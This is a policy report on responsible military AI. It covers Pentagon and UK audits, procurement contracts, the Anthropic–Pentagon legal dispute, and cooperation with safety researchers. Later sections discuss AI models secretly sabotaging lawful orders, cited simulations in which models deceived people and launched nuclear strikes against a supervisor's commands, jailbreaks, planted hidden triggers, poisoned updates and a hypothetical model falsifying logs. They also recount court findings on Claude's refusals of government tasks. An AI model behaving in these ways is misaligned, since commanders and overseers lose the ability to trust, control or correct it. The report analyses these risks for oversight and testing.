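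The 2022 pathway divides the work into 64 tasks, called lines of effort, which are meant to supply the tools, procedures and resources for applying the principles throughout a system's life. In April 2026, nearly four years later, 29 of them were unfinished. That count does not measure how much work remains, because the tasks differ in size. One of the first tasks the Pentagon completed required each service and agency to name or hire a lead for responsible AI, which is much easier than building and validating a test tool.

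The Pentagon's AI office writes guidance on responsible AI, and the services and agencies apply it. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the central team, including an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office down a level, so it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

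The services and agencies are supposed to solve shared problems in a working council, which did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, staff from four organisations said that during the gap they had run into difficulties that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and struggled to find out what others were doing. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warns that it could stop meeting again.

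GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email, but GAO has set no completion date and still lists both as open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce. The Pentagon's record on those is a reason to doubt that it will act on the new ones. In August 2024 it planned to label its AI jobs in personnel records by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish the work. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

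These delays began before Hegseth made speed a priority. In November 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the AI office was overdue with both an AI policy and a plan to carry out the department's AI strategy. As a result, staff elsewhere were unclear about the AI office's responsibilities, and its role became confused with that of the chief information officer.

### What ten cases can show

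Between June and August 2025, GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use of AI.

| Subject | Answers from the ten organisations |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | Four said their system had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | Seven expected it; three did not know |
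| Operational risks | Six had identified them; four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |

More organisations had started to set up oversight bodies than had identified the risks those bodies would oversee. Two of the answers also described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, so a team that trained a classifier on secret images could not use the tools. The Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models.

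GAO acknowledges that the survey cannot be used to estimate a figure for the whole department. The ten were not a random sample, and even if they had been, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

GAO did not test any of the systems. An audit of this kind counts posts, meetings and documents, which can be a poor guide to safety because a fully staffed office could still approve an inaccurate classifier. The audit is stronger evidence about particular safeguards. For instance, if the people responsible for a system do not know whether anyone will monitor its outputs, monitoring may not reveal that the system fails in snow.

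### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at the Pentagon in 1983 to judge, independently of the services, whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director's office also wrote the Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46. He argued that it did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

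The services conduct most operational tests themselves, so the staff cut need not reduce the number of tests. But it leaves fewer people who can tell a service that its test was too easy. One of them might ask, for example, why every flight for the drone-image classifier took place in July. No public audit has measured whether tests of AI have become worse since the staff cut. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would give the office new duties for autonomous weapons, despite its smaller staff and the proposed budget cut.

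### Whether the buying rules cover AI

The Pentagon acquires most of its custom AI software through a procedure called the Software Acquisition Pathway. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the procedure's rules tell a project team what to do about AI. They traced two hypothetical programmes, one with AI and one with conventional software, through the planning documents and decisions that the procedure requires. At each point they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for the needs of AI.

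The rules consistently supported delivery in small steps and general cybersecurity. They dealt weakly or not at all with controlling training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain it and managing a decline in its performance. They covered AI testing explicitly only when Lugo and Davis added supplementary guidance to the 2020 core instruction.

A diligent team could find much of what it needs, but Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that it may have to use. They conclude that project offices depend on inconsistent local interpretation. A team buying the drone-image classifier would learn from the core instruction that it needs a test strategy, but might not learn there that it should decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy would require retraining. Lugo and Davis recommend an AI branch of the pathway instead of a separate procedure.

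They collected the documents in November 2025, before NSPM-11 ordered standard test methods, so newer guidance may fill some gaps. They also compared the documents with an imaginary programme. This can show that an instruction is missing, but not how a team would act, since an experienced team might do the right thing without the instruction and a careless team might ignore it even if it were clear.

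### Britain's assessment of itself

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers of 17 defence organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. It describes the ministry's progress as "at a formative stage". All the officers identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the main difficulty. Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while some were not yet using AI.

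The officers were reporting on their own organisations, and the ministry describes their role as strategic, not technical. They do not develop, test or certify systems. Their admissions of weakness are therefore more convincing than their reassurances. For example, the report asserts that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but gives no counts of systems, incidents or failed tests that a reader could use to check this. Its summary says the report's recommendations will be implemented, but the published version does not list them.

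The report also found that most organisations had a strong understanding of where they used AI. However, a freedom of information request in November 2026 revealed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026). This finding concerns policy documents rather than weapons, but officials could still make a bad decision if they relied on a fact that the AI had invented.

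Two studies from outside the ministry examined how easily project teams can apply JSP 936, the directive that sets the ministry's AI rules. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a close reading of the directive's requirements that identifies eight areas of difficulty. They include whether the evidence and argument are adequate, how to manage the evidence, how people interact with AI, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow consider the directive a sound foundation but think teams need better methods, guidance and skills to apply it. Because they studied the directive's text, they can identify where projects are likely to struggle but not how many have.

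*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with government officials and companies, held between August and October 2025. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses safety and performance in general, but called its ability to assure AI "nascent" and "not mature". One thought the intelligence agencies generally assured AI well. They had adopted AI earlier and built up their own staff and tools. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, keeps a record for each model, which has to pass both a technical and a policy review.

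Defence has fewer such specialists, and several interviewees called outside assurance companies "critical" to it. These companies often cannot see the training data or learn how a force will use the system, and many specialise in frontier models, although defence also needs help with older kinds of AI. Buyers have no certificate to help them recognise a competent assessor, and some assume that anything the ministry has bought has already been assured. Interviewees also suspected that suppliers who vouch for their own products do not assess them impartially.

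Fifteen interviews can reveal problems but cannot show how common they are. Some of the companies interviewed would also profit from a larger assurance market, which the study set out to encourage. The skills shortage is better established, because the ministry's own officers reported it separately.

### Contracts, supplier evidence and updates

A ministry with few specialists depends heavily on its contracts. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain why the usual procurement procedure suits AI badly. It was designed for hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which the United States conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. It moves through fixed stages towards a finished product, and its acceptance tests rely on the product behaving the same way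 each time. *White paper* (2026), a study of how civilian research reaches defence, describes a similar mismatch between a single delivery date and AI models that developers expect to change daily.

Goussac and Boulanin want states to keep the ability to test suppliers' claims themselves, and to write responsible-AI requirements before they invite bids. They also want states to publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates, test procedures and documentation. If a defence ministry announced that a vehicle classifier must miss no more than one vehicle in ten across its whole operational design domain, companies could design for that from the start. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states that have sped up their buying apply their responsible-AI commitments in practice, so their study is better evidence of what a good procedure would need than of how well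 existing ones work.

Since April 2026, Britain has bought software and AI through a fast-track procedure meant to take three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average, according to Di Cooke's CSIS paper *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The paper argues that the reform has sped up buying without adapting contracts to AI, and it proposes new contract terms.

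| Gap in present contracts | Proposed term | Effect for the drone-image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms cover patents, designs and technical documents | Rights to training data, model parameters and test data | Another company could retrain it for winter |
| Access depends on the supplier's cooperation | A neutral third party holds copies of the model and its data | The ministry could keep it running if the supplier failed |
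| The supplier may build on undisclosed outside models | A list of outside models, components and hosting countries | Testers would know if an enemy could download a related model |
| The directive asks for monitoring "at an appropriate rate" | Agreed triggers for retraining, and a named person to decide | A sudden fall in flags per flight would require a decision |
| Buyers often treat upkeep as an optional extra | A protected budget for monitoring and retraining | Somebody would have the time to notice the fall |

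Re-testing after updates is the hardest of these problems, because fully approving each new version could take longer than the version stays in use. CSIS recommends a quicker route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operational domain, while a new design or domain would still need full approval. This distinction is useful, but even a routine update should have to pass the old tests again, because retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting. Repeating the tests is quick for a classifier, which can sort 1,000 labelled images in minutes, but expensive for a munition.

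The Pentagon could learn from its own purchases which contract terms work, but its officials told GAO that they were not prepared to collect such lessons because department policy did not require it. GAO gave terms on data rights and testing as examples of what agencies could share.

### The argument over speed

Supporters of rapid adoption first point to competition with rivals. Goussac and Boulanin describe how the United States and China have treated military AI as a competition for a decade, and how an advantage on the battlefield in Ukraine can disappear within months as the other side adapts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* calls for an "urgent and decisive step change" and describes a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to achieve it. Companies with products to sell make the same argument. Goussac and Boulanin caution that there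 is too little precise information to evaluate how much AI has contributed in recent wars.

Soldiers can also die because of delay. Suppose a system that warns of incoming drones would save two soldiers a month, and further tests would take three months. Six soldiers would die during the wait. If there is a 5% chance of a hidden fault that the tests would find and that would otherwise kill 60 people, testing saves three lives on average, and the force should field the system at once. If the chance is 20%, testing saves twelve, and the force should wait. The argument for fielding a system early to save soldiers' lives therefore holds for only some systems, and a force needs at least some testing to tell which.

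The complaint about bureaucracy is easier to accept. An official told Karner and colleagues that "you'll get one model a decade" if the ministry buys AI the way it buys tanks. Much of the delay that Goussac and Boulanin describe comes from paperwork and from approvals given one after another, so a ministry could cut those and keep the tests.

The chance to learn from use is perhaps the best argument for deploying military AI quickly, since no test range reproduces a war. Cole and Wilkinson report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train models on battlefield data. But an army learns from use only if somebody records the failures and passes them on. Three of the ten organisations in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor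 their system, and the council that should have spread such lessons did not meet for months.

Cole and Wilkinson, however, argue that rapid investment without safeguards such as mandatory testing may undermine the security it is meant to provide. Rushed evaluation may also defeat its own purpose if operators refuse to use the resulting systems. The Pentagon's 2022 pathway similarly presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. The British senior officers' report warns that staff may not use AI tools if their organisations lack the skills to buy them well. The West Point experiment offers some support, since cadets changed their answers less often when researchers described the adviser as still in testing.

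None of these audits and surveys measured whether operators trust hurriedly tested tools less. Too much trust is also a danger, as the reported overreliance on Maven at Minab suggests. Operators may trust a tool too much if they do not know how little testing it has had.

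## How defence bodies and safety researchers can share principles

AI companies, universities and nonprofits such as METR have much of the expertise that American and British defence organisations lack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that militaries worldwide worry about their lack of AI expertise, yet technical experts remain underrepresented in debates about military AI. Cooperation is harder because defence organisations and outside experts often use similar words for different things.

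### Two vocabularies

| Defence principle | Nearest idea in safety research | What both could measure | Where the meanings part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Absence of reward hacking and other misconduct | Failures and false reports in a fixed number of runs | Defence testers start from the task; safety researchers also ask how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking |
| Robust | Resistance to attack and to distribution shift | Loss of accuracy with snow, patches or planted text | Defence bodies expect attacks from an enemy; safety researchers also expect them from users |
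| Steerable | Alignment with intended aims | Orders completed, openly refused or secretly sabotaged | Whose aims prevail when the developer and the commander disagree |
| Controllable | AI control: safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned | Time taken to detect and stop a planted fault | Defence bodies also fear interference by a vendor; safety researchers mainly fear the model |
| Traceable | Interpretability: explaining a model's output from its internal workings | Share of planted faults that investigators can explain | A record of what happened may not reveal its cause |
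| Accountable | No close technical equivalent; outside audits come nearest | Whether a named person can explain and stop the system in an exercise | Officers answer to a chain of command, developers to customers, courts and the public |

Defence bodies and safety researchers mean different things by robustness, which could mislead a buyer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. Safety researchers count it as an attack even when it comes from an authorised user, whereas a commander may see it as a way to get the model to work. A commander who buys a model advertised as robust to jailbreaks may therefore get one whose refusals are harder to override.

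Defence bodies' and safety researchers' ideas of control are easier to combine. A force that fears a vendor's interference and a researcher who fears a misaligned model both need logs that the model cannot alter, limits on its permissions and a way to stop it. They could plant a misbehaving agent in an exercise and measure how long the staff take to notice and disconnect it. The result would be useful whether a real agent misbehaved because of bad training, an enemy or a supplier.

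### What a steerable model should refuse

Steerability is the hardest principle to share. A military wants a model that follows lawful orders, while some developers want one that refuses even some lawful uses. Both want some refusals, since soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders and a commander has no use for a planning agent that would help attack a hospital. The two sides disagree about who may set limits beyond those in the law.

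Both sides also have reason to want a model to refuse openly rather than secretly do poor work. Suppose testers give the convoy planner 300 lawful orders, and it completes 285, openly refuses 12 and secretly does poor work on 3. An army might count 15 failures, while the developer might defend the 12 refusals. Neither could accept the 3 poor plans, because an officer who believes a plan is sound will send the convoy. The two sides could agree on a limit for secret sabotage even if they disagree about what the model may refuse.

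AI models can also disobey in ways that neither developers nor generals would defend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues with 12 language models, in which models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Stronger reasoning did not remove the problem in these simulations.

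### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of what followed is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the ruling, Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the terms by technical means.

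In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth ordered a similar term for all Pentagon AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the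 designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

In May the Pentagon increased its number of AI vendors to eight. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. Having more vendors makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, but it doesn't give the Pentagon a choice of limits on use, because Hegseth's order applies the same term to all of them.

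Anthropic had sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the government had denied the company a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had gone beyond the law he cited. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

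The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, a 2018 act on supply chain security. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the exclusion of Claude on 25 September. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk, and found that the exclusion did not punish the company for its opinions, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

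Because the rulings concern different laws, both can stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own and its contractors' systems under the 2018 act, while the California ruling blocks the wider measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had apparently not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant it.

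### Each side's reasons

Anthropic gave a technical reason for refusing autonomous warfare. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such work, given how grave a mistake could be, and that the company based its limits on what it knew about how its models fail. Tests can support or refute the claim about reliability. The Pentagon could specify a task, set an error rate and ask Anthropic which conditions were likely to make Claude fail. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. A contract could therefore prohibit a use until the model passes agreed tests, rather than ban it permanently or allow it immediately.

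The objection to surveillance is different, because a model that works perfectly could make surveillance worse. An agency might lawfully hold separate records of people's travel, purchases and contacts, and a model could combine them into profiles of millions of Americans. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for this. No accuracy test can settle whether he is right, because the question is what the law should allow. "Any lawful use" leaves that question to the government's own lawyers until legislators and courts respond, which may take years for a new technology.

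The Pentagon's main reason is that elected leaders and their appointees, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty during operations. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government. Officers can't plan around a tool if they have to call the vendor for permission to use it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had once suggested that the military would have to call it in real time for an exception to its limits.

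Anthropic answered that it had never tried to limit its technology's use in a particular operation. Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned one such use, but he named no action the company took to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

The two courts also described Claude's refusals differently. According to Stanciuc, the Washington majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Judge Lin examined one of these refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, not the version for national security users, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Civilian refusals are therefore weak evidence about the military version, but they show that a model's training can restrict a user when the contract does not.

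Elected control is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk. The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic after designating it, and Michael wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Washington ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Suppliers that fear such a label may be slower to tell the Pentagon that a model is unfit for a task.

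### Updates and the withdrawal of a faulty model

NSPM-11 bars vendors from disabling a fielded system or materially changing it without approval. For Claude, the ban on disabling systems matched existing practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The company also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before operational use. The rule changes more for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company could otherwise alter or withdraw it at will.

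The bar protects troops from losing a tool during an operation, but it also removes a safeguard. If a developer discovers that its model falsifies logs after a certain phrase, it can withdraw the public version within an hour, but the military copy keeps running until an official acts. The developer can only send a warning and offer a replacement. If testing the replacement takes 30 days, the force must choose between the faulty model, an older one and none.

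An agency that takes over the power to switch off a model therefore needs someone ready to use it. A contract could require the vendor to report serious faults within a day, and a named official to decide within another day whether to withdraw the model. The force could also keep an earlier approved version ready to load, so that withdrawing a model does not leave a headquarters without its planning tool.

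Government lawyers dropped the claim that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. The general worry is reasonable, since an update could contain a hidden trigger like those that Souly and colleagues planted. But Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon is worried about hidden triggers, it should check every vendor's updates, including those from companies that accept its terms.

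### Routes for cooperation

Unclassified stand-in tasks are the easiest way to begin. A defence body takes a secret problem, keeps its structure and replaces the facts with invented ones. Jensen and colleagues did something similar when they published their crisis scenarios. Outsiders cannot tell whether a score on such a task predicts performance on the real one. A team with security clearances could test ten models on both versions and publish only whether the ranking was the same. Some of the stand-in tasks would have to stay private so that developers could not train on them.

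Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, while the Pentagon's target for fielding new models is 30 days. A ministry would therefore have to clear outside testers long before it knew which models they would examine. Cleared testers also lose much of their freedom to publish. Cloud providers' tests of Claude are an existing example of outside assessment, but a provider that sells access to a model has a commercial interest in approving it.

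Joint red-teaming would combine the developer's knowledge of a model with the military's knowledge of an enemy. Companies may hesitate to reveal weaknesses to a customer who can use them in a price negotiation or pass them to a rival. DARPA's SABER programme already pays companies to help attack battlefield AI, but it does not cover frontier models. Access to those models can depend on the developer's own programme, as the NSA's access to Mythos did until the agency lost it in June. A separate testing agreement could preserve access when the developer and the government disagree about how a model is used. This seems possible, since Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos and discussed further collaboration with the White House in April, while it was suing the government.

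According to the court record, Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude, so it learns of a fault only if the Pentagon reports it. Incident reports could fill this gap. METR's public collection of agent incidents is a working example, but it can't include cases that remain secret. A military report could omit the place, target and unit but still give the model version, kind of task and fault. Companies also fear that reporting will lead to lawsuits and lost sales. American aviation reduces a similar fear by letting pilots report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. A comparable body for AI would need to be independent and have staff with security clearances.

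Common standards can help people compare results even when they cannot share data. Civilian and defence engineers already have an international standard for assurance cases. The test methods that NSPM-11 ordered could become another if the White House clears them for publication. Each company has an interest in measures that favour its own models. A standard could define secret refusals and how to count them, and let each buyer decide how many are acceptable.

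Test ranges let researchers apply their methods to data they aren't allowed to take away. AISI's practice networks do this for hacking, and Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs let Britain train models on battlefield data. The American range that NSPM-11 calls for has produced no public results. Secrecy can also limit which scores are published, because an enemy who saw a detailed list of failures would learn which camouflage works. A range might therefore give researchers full results but publish only a pass or fail for each broad condition.

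### Whether researchers should help

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control for military AI. They reason that agreements between rivals need verification, and that AI has no accepted equivalent of the instruments nuclear inspectors use. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No similar measurement can prove that a model will not escalate a crisis, and methods for reading a model's internals are too immature to convince all experts.

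The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Fujimoto and Benz's point that people with technical skill must build the missing instruments, because diplomats cannot. But they acknowledge that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital rather than physical, and that it may change faster than negotiators can work. They also accept that the time for formal AI arms control may not have come. Even the nuclear model has weakened, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Researchers could more plausibly start with confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information about their systems without agreeing to limit them.

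Simmons-Edler and colleagues want researchers involved because rules written without them can fail to cover systems already in use. One influential definition of an autonomous weapon includes only machines that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which excludes most current weapons. This is a good argument for researchers advising on rules, but it does not by itself justify their helping to build or improve a weapon.

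Opponents of cooperation fear that it speeds up an arms race. In 2018 thousands of Google employees demanded that the company leave Project Maven, and Google did not renew its contract. The protest kept some people from doing work they thought wrong, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, and the Maven system now used in war comes from Palantir. By mid-2025 Google had a new agreement with the Pentagon for frontier models.

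The effect of a company's refusal depends on how easily the buyer can find another supplier, so one case cannot show that refusal never works. The Pentagon's conduct towards Anthropic is mixed evidence of how easy that is. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, but he also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and allowed six months to replace it. One company's refusal may therefore delay the buyer without changing the outcome, unless its competitors refuse too.

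Testing can also slow an arms race. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think policymakers who are unsure what military AI can do may overestimate it and invest heavily for fear of falling behind. Publishing a test in which a weapon failed in snow could reduce that fear, though publishing a success could increase it. Assurance also removes a reason to delay fielding. Even if researchers' help cut each system's chance of a serious failure by three quarters, the expected number of failures would rise if the force then fielded more than four times as many systems.

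The objection about legitimacy has some experimental support, since the West Point cadets relied more on an adviser labelled as tested. An official might gain the same trust for a system by naming a respected laboratory, even if the laboratory examined it only briefly. Researchers can reduce this danger by insisting, before they start, on the right to publish what they did and did not test and whether the system failed. If classification prevents publication, they should at least be able to report to a legislature or an independent inspector.

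Publication rights do not prevent the misuse of steerability research, because a method that makes a model follow its user's aims more faithfully also works for a user who wants to spy on citizens. Researchers who help develop such methods rely on the user's laws and institutions to prevent such misuse, so working for one government may be defensible when the same work for another is not. This concern applies less to research on detecting secret sabotage or preserving logs, because that research helps investigators learn what a system did, though a government could still keep the results from the public.

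The choice also affects people who never agreed to military work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that defence programmes can absorb university laboratories without clear disclosure or a way to opt out, and that secrecy rules may then limit publication and foreign collaboration. A student who joined an image recognition project could find that it has become a targeting project with secret results. A university can prevent this by requiring a separate agreement for military work and letting staff decline it without losing their jobs. A defence ministry would have fewer researchers under this rule, but all of them would know that their work was military.
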